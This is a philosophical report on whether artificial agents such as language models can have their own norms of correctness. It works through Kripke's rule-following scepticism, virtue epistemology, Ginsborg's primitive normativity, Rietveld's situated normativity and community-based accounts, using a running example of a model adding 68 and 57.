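# Can artificial agents have their own norms of correctness, grounded in what they do?

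## Correct, probable and taken to be correct

Norms of correctness sort acts and outputs into right and wrong ones. A heart or a mechanical blood pump can pump well or badly, and a belief can be true or false. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts both kinds of assessment as normativity in the broad sense. Artificial agents (programs and robots that act or answer without a person guiding each step) are subject to many such norms because people check what they produce. Philosophers of mind and language ask whether an artificial agent could also have norms of its own, which arise from what it does. The debate draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and on the sceptical argument that Saul Kripke found in them and set out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Language models, the programs behind chatbots,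 are an awkward test case because they primarily compute how likely a piece of text is.

In this report, a performance is any act or output that one can assess as right or wrong, such as a move, a report or an answer. A standard of correctness is what a performance must meet to be right, whether or not anyone thinks it is right.

### Four things in one sum

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "68 + 57 =". It gives every string of text some probability of coming next. In this invented example, it gives 0.55 to "125", 0.25 to "one hundred and twenty-five", 0.12 to "115", 0.0001 to "5", and the remainder to everything else.

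Each of these is an output probability, the probability a language model gives to a string of text after a given prompt. The usual notation is p(y|x), with x for the prompt and y for the string. The model builds the figure up from the successive fragments y₁, y₂, y₃ of the string:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

A system's confidence is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The 0.55 is a poor measure of it, partly because "125" and "one hundred and twenty-five" are the same answer and split the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can compete for probability in a multiple-choice test although either would be right, and a wrong option may then come out on top. The natural fix is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same answer, and *Increasing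 Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the model's preferred answer this way. In the example, the number 125 would get 0.80.

But 0.80 is still a probability of text. If the prompt were changed to "A pupil who forgot to carry the one wrote: 68 + 57 =", a good predictor of text should put most of its probability on "115". The same system could, without inconsistency, give "115" a high output probability and have almost no confidence that 115 is the sum.

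Whether the answer is correct is a separate question. The sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and no number inside the model changes that.

Finally, a system takes 125 to be correct when it treats that answer as right, by asserting it, using it in the next step of a calculation, and giving it up when a check contradicts it. A cash register prints totals without taking them to be correct or incorrect. Giving an answer a high confidence score does not amount to taking it to be correct either, if nothing else in the system uses the score.

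Confidence and correctness meet in the notion of calibration, the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence q,

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

If a system is calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers in which it has a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a single answer cannot have it. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 0.7 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers can measure how well calibrated a model is only if they have the right answers. Calibration is defined in terms of correctness, so it cannot explain what correctness is.

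### Truth and likely text

An answer is correct or incorrect regardless of how confident the person or language model giving it is. The worry about language models is often put as a contrast between a person's answer, which is correct or incorrect, and a model's, which is merely probable, and as it stands this contrast is misleading. An accountant who has just added a long column may be 98 per cent sure of her total. Like everyone who can make mistakes, she has only a degree of confidence, but nobody concludes that she was looking for a probability and had no interest in the total.

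So the presence of probabilities settles nothing. What matters is the thing estimated. The accountant's 98 per cent is an estimate that the total is true to the column. A language model's output probability is, to begin with, an estimate that certain text comes next, and it has a calibration condition of its own:

P(y comes next | p(y|x) = q) = q

A system could satisfy this condition perfectly and do badly on the earlier one. If people keep writing down a mistake, a system that correctly predicts what comes next will repeat it. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how models generate answers that mimic popular misconceptions, a failing that a test called TruthfulQA revealed.

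For plain sums the two targets mostly coincide, because most of the sums people write down are right. The 0.80 could then serve equally well as an estimate of either, and a good record on plain sums would not reveal which. Only cases like the careless pupil's pull them apart. (Developers also train models to give right answers, and a model with such training is no longer a pure predictor of text, so the question of what its probabilities estimate arises afresh.)

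One might hope to settle the matter by looking at what the system is *for*. That raises the question of who decides.

### Whose standard it is

A thermometer shows 18 degrees in a room at 21 because someone fixed its scale three degrees off. It still obeys the laws of physics, but its reading is wrong because people use it to tell the temperature. The reading fails a derived norm, a standard that applies to a system only because designers or users hold the system to it. An intrinsic norm, by contrast, applies to a system because of what the system itself is or does.

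A chess program is a harder case. It generates candidate moves, scores them and discards the ones that lose, which looks much like self-criticism. If the sign of the score is reversed, the program will search for ways to get itself checkmated, and it may be very good at it. We could then describe it as a terrible chess player or as a fine player of a variant in which the loser wins, and the running code is the same under both descriptions. The programmer's purpose, or the occasion on which someone uses the program, determines which description applies, so the norm of winning also looks derived, even though the program evaluates and rejects moves itself.

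Derived norms can still be real. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends norms for artefacts against philosophers who hold that only human agents fall under norms. One way to explain such norms away is to treat them as expectations. Vaesen replies that we expect a dropped pen to fall but would not call it a bad pen if it floated, whereas a pen that releases no ink is a bad pen. Another way is to treat talk about the artefact as shorthand for what its designer ought to have done. Vaesen replies with the example of an old car that no longer starts, which fails to do what cars ought to do even though its manufacturer did everything a manufacturer could. He grants that these examples may not be decisive. They still make it hard to deny that the thermometer is really wrong.

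*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* likewise argues that a language model's outputs can have meaning and truth-value derivatively, through the intentions behind its design. If that is right, "125" is true and "115" is false when a chatbot prints them, and it is wrong to dismiss both as noise. But this would not settle whether the chatbot has any norms of its own.

### Seeming right and being right

An example from Wittgenstein counts against the idea that a system could supply its own standard of correctness through how things seem to it. Someone decides to write "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation returns. The diarist can't define "S" in public words, and nothing outside their own impression bears on whether today's sensation is the same one. Wittgenstein concludes that in such a case whatever seems right is right, and that this only means we can't talk about "right" here.

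The trouble is that the diarist has nothing to get wrong, so it has nothing to do with poor memory, which makes a person get something wrong.

The same point applies to the model. Suppose someone stipulates that, for the model, the correct continuation is whichever string has the highest output probability. On the invented figures, "125" is then correct, but "115" would have been correct if the figures had favoured it. The model could never make a mistake under this stipulation, so the stipulation doesn't set a standard of correctness. For there to be a standard, it must be possible for the system to take an incorrect answer to be correct.

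Wittgenstein also compares a certain kind of checking to buying more copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. Asking the same model the same question twice is often like that. A second run can expose a random slip, because it may come out differently, but it will repeat an error built into the process.

None of this shows what makes being right different from seeming right. For addition, the answer looks obvious: there is a rule that gives 125, and anyone who answers 115 has broken it.

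### Kripke's argument

Kripke's argument goes after that answer. Suppose that Anna has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. (The particular figure is unimportant, since everyone's history of adding stops somewhere.) She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. Her answer is correct in two senses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* keeps apart. In the arithmetical sense, 125 is the sum of the two numbers. In the metalinguistic sense, 125 is the answer that fits what Anna means by "+". Kripke's imaginary sceptic has no quarrel with arithmetic. He asks about what Anna means, and suggests that she has always used "+" for a different function, "quus":

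x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Anna has done fits plus and quus equally well. If she meant quus all along, she should answer 5 to go on as before.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. The sceptic lets Anna assume a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind, body and past behaviour, so a better brain scan would not help her answer. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, infers that the problem is not fundamentally about knowledge. Someone who had all the facts and still could not point to the one that makes it plus would have to conclude that there is no such fact.

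Anna might say that she learned a procedure for adding, which for 68 and 57 means counting out a heap of 68 marbles and a heap of 57, pushing them together and counting the lot. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she has always meant "quount", which agrees with counting in every case she has met so far. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further rule she gives for applying the word "count". Boghossian draws the general lesson that correctness cannot all come from following rules. To follow a rule, in the ordinary sense, is to try to bring one's behaviour into line with a rule one has grasped, and a grasped rule already has content that behaviour can fit or fail to fit.

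Pointing out that plus is simpler than quus doesn't help either. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about the facts to another, but the sceptic wants to know what the fact is.

A more promising reply appeals to what Anna *would* do rather than what she has done. She is disposed to answer 125, and on the dispositional theory of meaning this is what it is to mean plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems that Kripke's sceptic raises for the theory.

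The first is that Anna's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. If we redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass has a disposition to break on Alpha Centauri although it will never get there, and that Anna's dispositions could likewise extend to numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answered, in later work, that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same glass, whereas Anna would need a brain the size of the universe. The theorist can specify that Anna, with such a brain, would carry out her intention to add, but that assumes she intends addition, which is the point in dispute.

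Another problem is how to account for error. Suppose Anna never carries when she adds, so her settled disposition is to answer 115. We want to call this a mistake. But if she means whatever function fits her dispositions, we can't, because she then means a function of her own whose correct value is 115, and she computes it correctly.

Kripke thought the last problem was the deepest. We can predict Anna's answer from her disposition, but the question was what she *should* answer. In his words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

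Philosophers dispute how much to read into that sentence. Some take it to mean that words come with obligations, and critics reply that no "ought" follows from the fact that a word means something. Boghossian himself takes it to mean only that for a word to have a meaning is for it to have conditions of correct use. This thinner reading is enough here. Even if meaning imposes no duties on anyone, something has to make some answers correct and others incorrect, and that requirement already raises the problems of finitude and error.

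### The argument applied to machines

A language model's dispositions can be written down as p(y|x) over all prompts, which fully specifies what the model is liable to print and how often. These dispositions are literally finite, because a model accepts only so much text, and a sum too long to fit has no output probability. A model with unlimited room would be a different model. If the model reliably gives "115" the highest probability, p(y|x) records this, but nothing in it marks the answer as a mistake. Past use doesn't settle the matter either, just as it didn't for Anna. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, treat the training data as the model's finite history of use and argue that success on any finite set of tests, however novel the items, doesn't establish which rule the model has acquired.

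Their experiments illustrate the point. They gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column, asked for every step, and scored the steps as well as the sum. On five-digit numbers, a model called Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits, it got only 39 per cent of sums right. These results are limited evidence, because a model may add correctly by another method and write out the steps badly, and the models tested were openly available ones of moderate size, well short of the strongest now in use. Kripke's argument does not depend on the failures, since the answers of a model with a perfect score at 35 digits would still fit some version of quus that differs from plus at a length nobody has tried.

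Having a program does not set a computer apart from Anna, because its physical features and outputs don't settle which program it is running, and so don't settle what it ought to print. Kripke considered machines too, and Feser (2012) presses the point in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Suppose a machine prints "5" for 68 + 57. It could be an adding machine that has broken down or a quadding machine that is working perfectly, depending on which program it is running. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* stresses that physical computers only ever realise an abstract program imperfectly, so one has to know which program is meant before counting any particular departure as a fault. In practice, the engineer has a specification that calls for addition. But then the engineer is the one who makes "5" an error, and the norm is as derived as the thermometer's.

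The argument applies to Anna first and to machines by extension, so if it showed that machines mean nothing by "+", it would show the same of her. Kripke calls that conclusion "insane and intolerable". People do mean addition, so something must close the gap in their case, and the question is whether an artificial system can have the same thing or something that plays the same role. Boghossian holds that there are facts about meaning and that they do not reduce to facts of any other kind. He may be right, but this gives no guidance on which systems have them. Kripke's own solution depends on agreement with a community.

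### Three demands

Any account of how a system could have norms of its own has to satisfy three demands.

An account of a system's own norms of correctness must allow the system to produce outputs that are wrong, even if it produces them regularly and with high confidence. A theory fails this requirement if it defines correct outputs as whatever the system is disposed to produce, or as whatever seems right to the system.

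The standard of correctness must belong to the system itself. A thermometer can be wrong, but only by the standards of the people who use it. If an account needs the designer's specification to classify a machine as a broken adder, it has explained only a norm derived from the designer.

The system must also be able to respond to its own errors. It has to revise an answer because the answer was wrong, and generally leave right answers alone. Suppose a model prints "115", adds that it forgot to carry the one, and replaces the answer with "125". If it would have done the same after a correct first answer, because such second thoughts are common in the text it learned from, then the error did not cause the correction.

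## Norms that arise in the performance itself

Anna could not point to a rule behind her answers that made 125 correct. Several philosophers have looked for the standard of correctness in the act of answering, either in what the performer aims at or in how each step strikes the performer. If they are right, a system might have its own norms without first grasping any rule. The model that changed its answer from 115 to 125, with a remark about a forgotten carry, is a good test case for their accounts.

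### The archer's aim

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), the epistemologist Ernest Sosa starts with the example of an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows her skill, and apt if it hits because of her skill. A gust of wind can carry a skilful shot wide, which leaves it adroit but inaccurate. If another gust then blows the arrow back into the bull's-eye, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target due to the wind and not her skill. Sosa treats belief as the same kind of performance. A belief is accurate if it is true, and someone who believes something aptly knows it.

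The model's change from 115 to 125 is accurate. But if the model prints the remark about carrying after every sum and then adds ten, it corrected this answer only by luck, much as the wind corrected the shot. An apt revision would have to come from a competence at finding carrying errors, and a model with that competence would leave most correct sums alone. Sosa's scheme therefore makes one of the three demands more precise, namely that a system revise an answer because it was wrong.

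Sosa later extended his account to cover the choice of performance. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), the huntress Diana can aim a shot well but choose it badly because the prey is too far away. In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), someone reading an optician's chart thinks she is only guessing the letters near the bottom, although her guesses are reliably right. Sosa holds that she names the letters aptly but does not *judge* that they are those letters, because judging means aiming to get it right through competence, and she meant only to guess. A model with an excellent record at arithmetic could be in the same position. To judge, it would need something like Diana's sense of her own range, which would have to come from its confidence rather than its output probability.

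All these grades presuppose an aim. The archer's aim is easy to identify because she picked the target. If she had been trying to frighten a bird off the target, we'd grade the same shot differently. The model's aim could be to give the correct sum, because a user asked for it, or to produce likely text. If the aim is to produce likely text, "115" is an accurate, adroit and apt response to the prompt about the careless pupil.

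Sosa doesn't restrict aims to conscious purposes. He allows that perceptual beliefs have the function of representing things correctly even if the perceiver intends nothing, so his account doesn't exclude artificial performers. But a function needs a source, and if that source is the designer's specification, the norm is derived, like the thermometer's. Sosa explains what it is to succeed or fail at an aim, but he leaves open whose aim it is.

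### A child who counts by twos

A performer may also treat a step as right without having any further aim. Hannah Ginsborg's *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) describes a child who can recite the numerals well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. She listened to other people recite "2, 4, 6, 8" and followed their example, without being given sums to do. When she says "42" after "40" and someone asks whether she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next, or belongs there. Yet she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" or have any idea what the step from 40 to 42 has in common with the step from 38 to 40.

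What the child claims for her "42" is an example of what Ginsborg calls primitive normativity. She takes her response to be appropriate without deriving this from a rule that she has already grasped. Ginsborg uses the idea against Kripke's sceptic, and her argument, applied to Anna, goes roughly like this:

1. Besides asking which fact made it true that Anna meant plus, the sceptic asks what entitles her to say that she should now answer 125, given how she has used "+" so far.
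2. Kripke assumes that Anna must establish what she meant before she can claim that 125 is the answer to give now.
3. The child shows that this assumption is false. She may legitimately say that 42 fits the numbers she has recited, and she relies on no claim about which rule she was following.
4. In the same way, Anna may say that 125 fits her past answers, whatever she meant by "+" when she gave them.
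5. A bare disposition to give sums makes no answer a mistake, any more than salt makes a mistake when it fails to dissolve. But if Anna is also disposed to take each sum she gives to be the fitting answer, she can fail to do what she is disposed to regard as fitting, and that is enough for a mistake.
6. So there is a fact of the kind the sceptic asked for. To mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum and, in doing so, to take that answer to fit one's earlier uses of "+".

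The argument depends mostly on step 3. Ginsborg defends it by appealing to what we would all say. If a child who had counted to 40 by twos asked us what comes next, we would tell her 42 without first asking which rule she had in mind. Ginsborg does not claim to refute the alternatives outright, namely that the child merely feels pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval, or that she has silently grasped the rule of adding two.

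She objects to both because neither explains how children learn. She compares the child with a parrot that a trainer has taught to say "green". If all the objects in the training were green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will still say "green" of a translucent green cup or a green apple. This depends not only on the training but also on the parrot's inborn tendency to go on from it in one way rather than another. Ginsborg explains the child's "42" in the same naturalistic way. But if a child who sorts green things into a box were only doing what the parrot does, it is hard to see how getting better at sorting would bring her any closer to grasping what green things have in common. And if she needed the concept of green before she could sort, she couldn't acquire it by sorting. Ginsborg proposes that the child takes a green spoon to *belong* with the other things in the box, which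 is more than the parrot does but less than grasping the concept.

Ginsborg also considers that a representation of "add two" in the child's cognitive system might explain why she says "42". Ginsborg has no objection to that, but the child has no access to the representation, so it can't be her ground for taking 42 to be appropriate. The same is true of language models. If researchers found a mechanism in the model that handles carrying, they would have explained why it prints "125", but not shown that the model takes 125 to be right.

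### Slips and settled errors

This account easily explains why Anna's occasional slip is a mistake. If she forgets to carry and says 115, she has not given the answer she was disposed to regard as fitting.

Settled errors are harder to account for. If Anna never carries and 115 always strikes her as the fitting answer, step 6 seems to make 115 correct by her own meaning. Ginsborg accepts the parallel result that "5" is the correct answer in the language of someone who means quus. But she adds that "5" is not appropriate to say, in the primitive sense, after a history of ordinary small sums. Such a speaker can therefore fail to meet this standard even when she does exactly what she is disposed to regard as fitting.

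But what makes that standard more than our own habit? Ginsborg considers a child to whom "43" seems just as fitting as "42" seems to the others. She denies that this child's claim to be right is as good as theirs. We may be able to think in theory that neither claim is better, but the intuition that 42 fits and 43 doesn't is stronger than that thought. She sees no need for a neutral principle to support it. She takes the same view of a prodigy who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128, listing the numbers on either side of each Mersenne prime (a prime one less than a power of two). The prodigy can justify her answer by this rule, but she owes us an explanation that a child who says "10" does not.

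I doubt this is the whole answer for an artificial system. Human children share a nature that leads nearly all of them to 42, and they grow up among adults who share it. A program that searches for formulas might well produce the prodigy's series. If we then call its answer unfitting, we rely on an intuition the program may not have, and the standard begins to look like one we impose on it.

Ginsborg assumes in this article that a refined theory of dispositions can deal with ordinary mistakes, including regular ones, and she refers to a defence elsewhere. The usual refinement ascribes dispositions based on ideal conditions, so Anna can be disposed to give sums even though carelessness interferes. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity (2019)* finds Ginsborg's answer to the problem of finite dispositions inadequate. It also objects that she gives up the idea that a speaker's understanding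 of a word guides its use, an idea it says we should keep.

### Does the attitude presuppose concepts?

The most persistent objection is that taking "42" to be appropriate seems to require the child to have the thought that it is appropriate, and Kripke's sceptic doubts that there are facts about the content of thoughts as well as the meaning of words.

Ginsborg raises this problem herself and partly concedes it. She grants that the child must have a concept of fitting or being appropriate, but she treats it as a special case. We come to grasp "green" or "plus" by going on from examples of the word's use, and the sceptic's argument relies on this. Our grasp of appropriateness doesn't seem to depend on examples in this way. She concludes that her account only partly reduces meaning, and that we have to accept at least one attitude whose content can't be explained by anything more basic.

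Thornton (2021), in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity*, thinks that the middle position fails on either of two readings. On the first, the child has no conception of what she is doing, so nothing in her own view of the matter distinguishes her from the parrot, and we can call her next step right only by applying an outside standard. On the second, she has a local conception, which she can express only by pointing and giving examples ("*this* goes with *those*"). Thornton prefers this reading as an account of how children learn. A child might at first sort only the vivid greens of toys and be unsure about very dark greens or clear green glass, and later widen her conception to match adults' use of "green". But a local conception is already a concept, so the sceptic can ask which concept it was, and appealing to primitive normativity no longer answers him.

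Thornton also turns one of Ginsborg's arguments against her. She says that the child must not only see "42" as going on in the same way but also grasp that the situation calls for going on in the same way. He replies that the child would also have to know that fitting is what counts in this game, because a different game could require each move to stand out from the ones before it.

Claudine Verheggen objects on behalf of philosophers who hold that meaning doesn't reduce to anything more basic. She argues that Ginsborg doesn't explain, as she promises to, how someone passes from merely telling things apart to understanding a word. An opposite complaint is that the account demands too much. Julia Tanney, whom Thornton quotes, imagines someone who solves a Rubik's Cube in a contest without any training. The judges wouldn't withhold the prize just because she had only acted in accordance with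 the rules. That seems right about the prize, and a cube-solving robot could win it too. But solving the cube is different from taking it to be solved, and the child differs from the parrot only in the second respect.

Ginsborg's article came out ten years before Thornton's, so she was replying to objections she foresaw. Her replies block the quick charge of circularity, but they don't meet Thornton's demand to know what the attitude consists in, since Ginsborg holds that it can't be broken down further. Leaving it unexplained may be acceptable in a theory of human meaning, because we already credit children with the attitude. It helps very little with the model that replaced 115 with 125, where the question is whether the model has the attitude at all.

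### The door that is not yet right

The philosopher Erik Rietveld describes what such an attitude is like while someone is at work. He uses "situated normativity" to mean a skilled person's ability to tell better from worse in a particular situation, and to show it in what they do. In one of his examples, taken from Wittgenstein, someone designing a door says, "Higher, higher, higher … oh, all right". In another, also from Wittgenstein, a tailor shows that a jacket's lapels are too wide by cutting them narrower. Rietveld calls the state behind such corrections directed discontent. The designer's dissatisfaction with the particular door in the drawing includes a sense of how to fix it, and fades when the door looks right.

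Sometimes the direction is much less clear. A writer looking for a word may reject several candidates, able to say only that each isn't right, before she finds one that will do. Even so, she can usually tell at once when one candidate is better than another, and each rejection can make it clearer what she wants. Most revisions of a draft are more like this than like correcting a sum.

In *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for 'higher' cognition*, Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018) place this discontent in a wider theory of skilled action. Someone writing an article at her desk could water the plants, rearrange her books or go home, but if all goes well, only the keyboard, the screen, her coffee and a small pile of papers draw her to act. She feels a tension in which something stands out as the thing to do. They explain her openness to the relevant possibilities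 by states of bodily readiness for action.

Discontent clearly lets a performer respond to errors, but it is less clear whether it can account for errors the performer doesn't notice. An apprentice can be content with a jacket too soon, which would be impossible if the right width were simply the one that ended the discontent. Rietveld avoids this problem by appealing to the tailor's training. An experienced tailor has learned to judge jackets over years of work among other tailors, so what satisfies him is usually, though not always, what the trade counts as good work. The discontent arises in the performance, but what it ought to respond to depends partly on a practice that other people maintain.

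When a model revises a draft, the text it has already printed becomes part of the input from which it computes what to print next, so the draft affects the model somewhat as the drawn door affects the designer. If the model prints "this sentence is clumsy" and then a smoother sentence, the remark may have worked like the designer's "higher", or the smoother sentence may have been coming anyway.

### What would show that a revision is more than an output

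A model that treats 125 as more fitting than 115 should behave differently from one that merely prints 125 after 115. Researchers could present 125 as the draft and 115 as the correction. A model that has only learned the pattern of a draft followed by an improvement will favour whichever answer comes second. Researchers could also give the model a correct draft and see whether it still reports a forgotten carry. Finally, they could ask for a further calculation that depends on the total and see which number the model uses.

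The careless pupil provides a sharper test. The model should print "115" when asked what the pupil wrote, but reject that answer when asked for the sum. A system that keeps the two questions apart, even when the conversation switches between them, makes some use of the difference between a correct answer and a likely one.

Intervening inside the model would tell us more. Suppose an internal state appears when a draft is faulty, varies with the fault, and disappears once the fault is gone. If suppressing that state stopped the model from revising but left it able to add, the state would play the same role as the tailor's discontent.

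Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, doubt that chatbots have norms that arise in their own performance. They discuss the philosopher Paul Horwich, who once suggested that a rule-follower can correct its own first inclination, though he also doubted that rule-following requires this. They claim that a language model revises its output only when explicitly prompted, because it lacks a further layer that could evaluate that output. They do not test this claim, and it poorly describes models trained to reason at length before answering, which often go back over a step that nobody has questioned. Such a model may, however, do this because written reasoning often does.

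Research on animals makes the difficulty clearer. Danón (2019), in *Animal Normativity*, applies Ginsborg's idea to creatures without language and suggests that a child who can't yet name colours would probably be upset to find that she had put an object in the wrong pile. Among chimpanzees, an adult's aggression towards an infant can set off an uproar among uninvolved females. Danón thinks that a primitive sense of what is inappropriate could explain this without a general thought such as "one must not hurt infants", although she leaves open whether it is the best explanation. The uproar is some evidence of such a sense because chimpanzees don't learn to protest from human writing. A language model has learned from a great deal of writing by indignant people, so when it prints that 42 "obviously" comes next, the word is much weaker evidence than it would be from the child. The reversed labels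 and the internal intervention are better evidence because they don't rely on what the model prints about itself.

### Whether the attitude needs consciousness

One answer is that no such test could be enough, because taking something to be appropriate is a conscious state. Ginsborg speaks of the "consciousness of appropriateness", and says it does not explain why the child goes on with "42", since the child's natural tendencies already explain that. So it seems that a child without this consciousness could recite all the same numerals and would be like the parrot. Rietveld's discontent is likewise a tension that the craftsman feels. On this view, a model without experience could make all the same corrections to a draft, but no draft would ever seem wrong to it.

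The other answer begins with a distinction between two senses of "conscious" that Ned Block drew in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995). A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Ginsborg objected that the child had no access to the hidden rule, and access would be enough to meet that objection. Horwich requires even less, since according to Janović and Babič he holds that someone can follow a rule implicitly without formulating it, understanding a formulation of it, or consciously deciding to act on it.

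I find this answer somewhat stronger because of Ginsborg's own case. She introduced the attitude partly to explain how sorting green things helps a child towards the concept of green. The attitude can help only if it affects what the child goes on to notice and do; otherwise the child would be no better placed than the parrot. We can then ask whether something without feeling could have the same effect. Perhaps only feeling can, and no one has ruled that out. But that would be a discovery about how the attitude has its effect, and it doesn't follow from the idea of taking a step to be appropriate.

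Consciousness would not be enough in any case. In an article in *Philosophical Problems in Science* (2025), Roman Krzanowski describes someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious, acts on purpose, and may well have a norm for the drawing. They may see that a bird's beak is crooked, feel dissatisfied, and fix it. An Egyptologist might be able to read the inscription as a true or false statement, but none of this lets the copyist be right or wrong about what it means. A model that polishes its sentences until they read well could be in the same position, whether or not it feels anything while doing so.

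## Norms that arise in shared practice

The person who copied hieroglyphs could learn to read them from people who already can, and those people would correct a misread sign. Many philosophers think that standards of correctness come from this kind of correction. They hold the community thesis, that rules, conventions and standards of correctness can exist only within communities. If they are right, nobody will find an intrinsic norm by examining one system on its own, and we should ask whether the system takes part in a practice with others.

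### The community thesis

Kripke's own solution was a version of this thesis. On his reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about Anna alone makes it true that she means plus. We say that she does when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we then rely on her as someone who can add. The philosopher Martin Kusch defends a stronger version, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone follows a rule only if an application of it can seem right to her without being right.
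2. When she applies a rule entirely on her own, her decisions about new cases settle what the rule requires, so whatever seems right to her is right.
3. Other people who follow the rule can refuse to accept her application, and then what seems right to her may not be right.
4. Nothing else makes this difference possible.
5. So she can follow a rule only as a member of a group that follows it too.

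An example makes Step 2 seem less strange. Suppose a woman resolves never to work on Sundays and tells nobody. One Sunday, she answers a question from a colleague who is also a friend. She can decide whether a favour to a friend counts as work, and either decision makes her rule more definite. If her husband had adopted the rule with her, he could object that she had been working, and she could turn out to be wrong.

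Most defenders of the thesis that following a rule requires a community are less strict than Kusch. They require only that the rule-follower once belonged to a community, so a castaway who learned to add at school can still add alone. Kripke is even more lenient, and allows us to count an isolated individual as following a rule if they pass the tests we apply to one another. A language model that adds reliably might pass these tests, but it would then follow the rule only in the sense that we are willing to say it does.

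Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who reject the thesis, imagine a solitary Crusoe who decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of dots and dashes. When he finds four dots in a row, he is annoyed, rubs one out and compares the rest with his master pattern. They take him to have corrected a mistake. Meredith Williams replies that nothing in his behaviour distinguishes correcting a mistake from changing the rule. The same doubt applies to the model that replaced 115 with 125. But it also applies to communities, since a sceptic could reinterpret what villagers do when they correct each other.

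Simon Blackburn argues that an individual can establish norms in whatever way a community does, because her past and present selves can agree or disagree much as neighbours do. Michael Esfeld replies that a past self can't object to the present one, so the present self's judgement always prevails. This reply is weaker for language models, because two copies of a model can run at the same time on different earlier text, and one can object to the other's answer. However, the copies have the same settled dispositions, so if the model never carries when it adds, a second opinion from its copy is not an independent check on the sum.

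Step 4, the claim that a person could not be incorrect at all without other people, is the most doubtful. Grant Gillett describes a castaway who marks his jars of dried fruit with red dye and then, after a change in his brain, stops seeing red properly. He concludes that he has no fruit left, but later finds some. Kusch replies that being surprised or disappointed is not the same as understanding that one was incorrect. That seems true, but it concerns what the castaway understands, not whether he could be incorrect.

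### Keeping score

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom describes what people do when they treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. He first rejects two simpler accounts of norms.

He calls one of them regulism, the view that a performance is correct when it conforms to an explicit rule. But people can also apply a rule correctly or incorrectly, and adding a further rule for applying it leads to the regress that Anna met with "count".

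The other account, regularism, identifies a norm with a regularity in what people do. Anna's past answers fit many regularities, including plus and quus, so the regularist has to say which one is the norm. A regularity alone also can't make a departure from it wrong. For example, a planet doesn't make a mistake when it strays from the orbit an astronomer predicted.

A regularist might add people's reactions to the account, so that a performance is incorrect if the group regularly punishes it. Brandom objects that people can punish wrongly too. A referee who penalises a fair tackle has made a mistake, even if he regularly penalises such tackles.

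Brandom therefore starts from a practice in which people already treat each other as having commitments and entitlements. Someone who makes a claim is committed to it and to whatever follows from it, and others may ask what entitles her to make it. Each participant keeps score of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to.

Suppose Ben looks at two prices, 68 and 57, and tells Anna that the bill comes to 115. On Anna's score, Ben is committed to 115 and also to 125, because 125 follows from the prices he has accepted, although he has never said it and may deny it. The two totals are incompatible, so Anna stops treating him as entitled to his claim and asks how he got it. He may add again and withdraw it, or he may point to a discount of ten that she overlooked, in which case she has to change her score.

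Anna's score differs from a prediction. Someone who wanted only to predict Ben's next remark might do well to expect "115" again, and wouldn't need to record that he is committed to 125. We could presumably ask a language model for both the prediction and the score, much as we could ask it what the careless pupil wrote and what the sum is. If it kept the two distinct through a long argument, and used the score to decide what to challenge, it would be doing at least part of what Brandom describes.

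### What is at issue and at stake

Brandom's picture fits an argument over a bill, where both sides know what would settle it. Joseph Rouse is more interested in practices whose participants disagree about what they are doing. On his view, a practice consists of performances that answer to one another, and is not held together by a shared rule or a common pattern of behaviour. A later performance can build on an earlier one, correct it or fail to take it up, and others can then hold that response to account. Participants are responding to something at issue between them, and something is at stake in how it turns out, but they may understand both differently.

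Naturalism, the attempt to understand everything without appeal to the supernatural, is a good example. Rouse (2015) argues in *Articulating the World* that no single formulation defines the project, because some of its main achievements changed what a naturalist has to accept. In the seventeenth century, many defenders of mechanical explanation rejected gravity acting at a distance as an occult idea, an objection that later science undermined. Rouse also credits determined critics of naturalism with advancing it, because they saw its difficulties more clearly than its supporters did.

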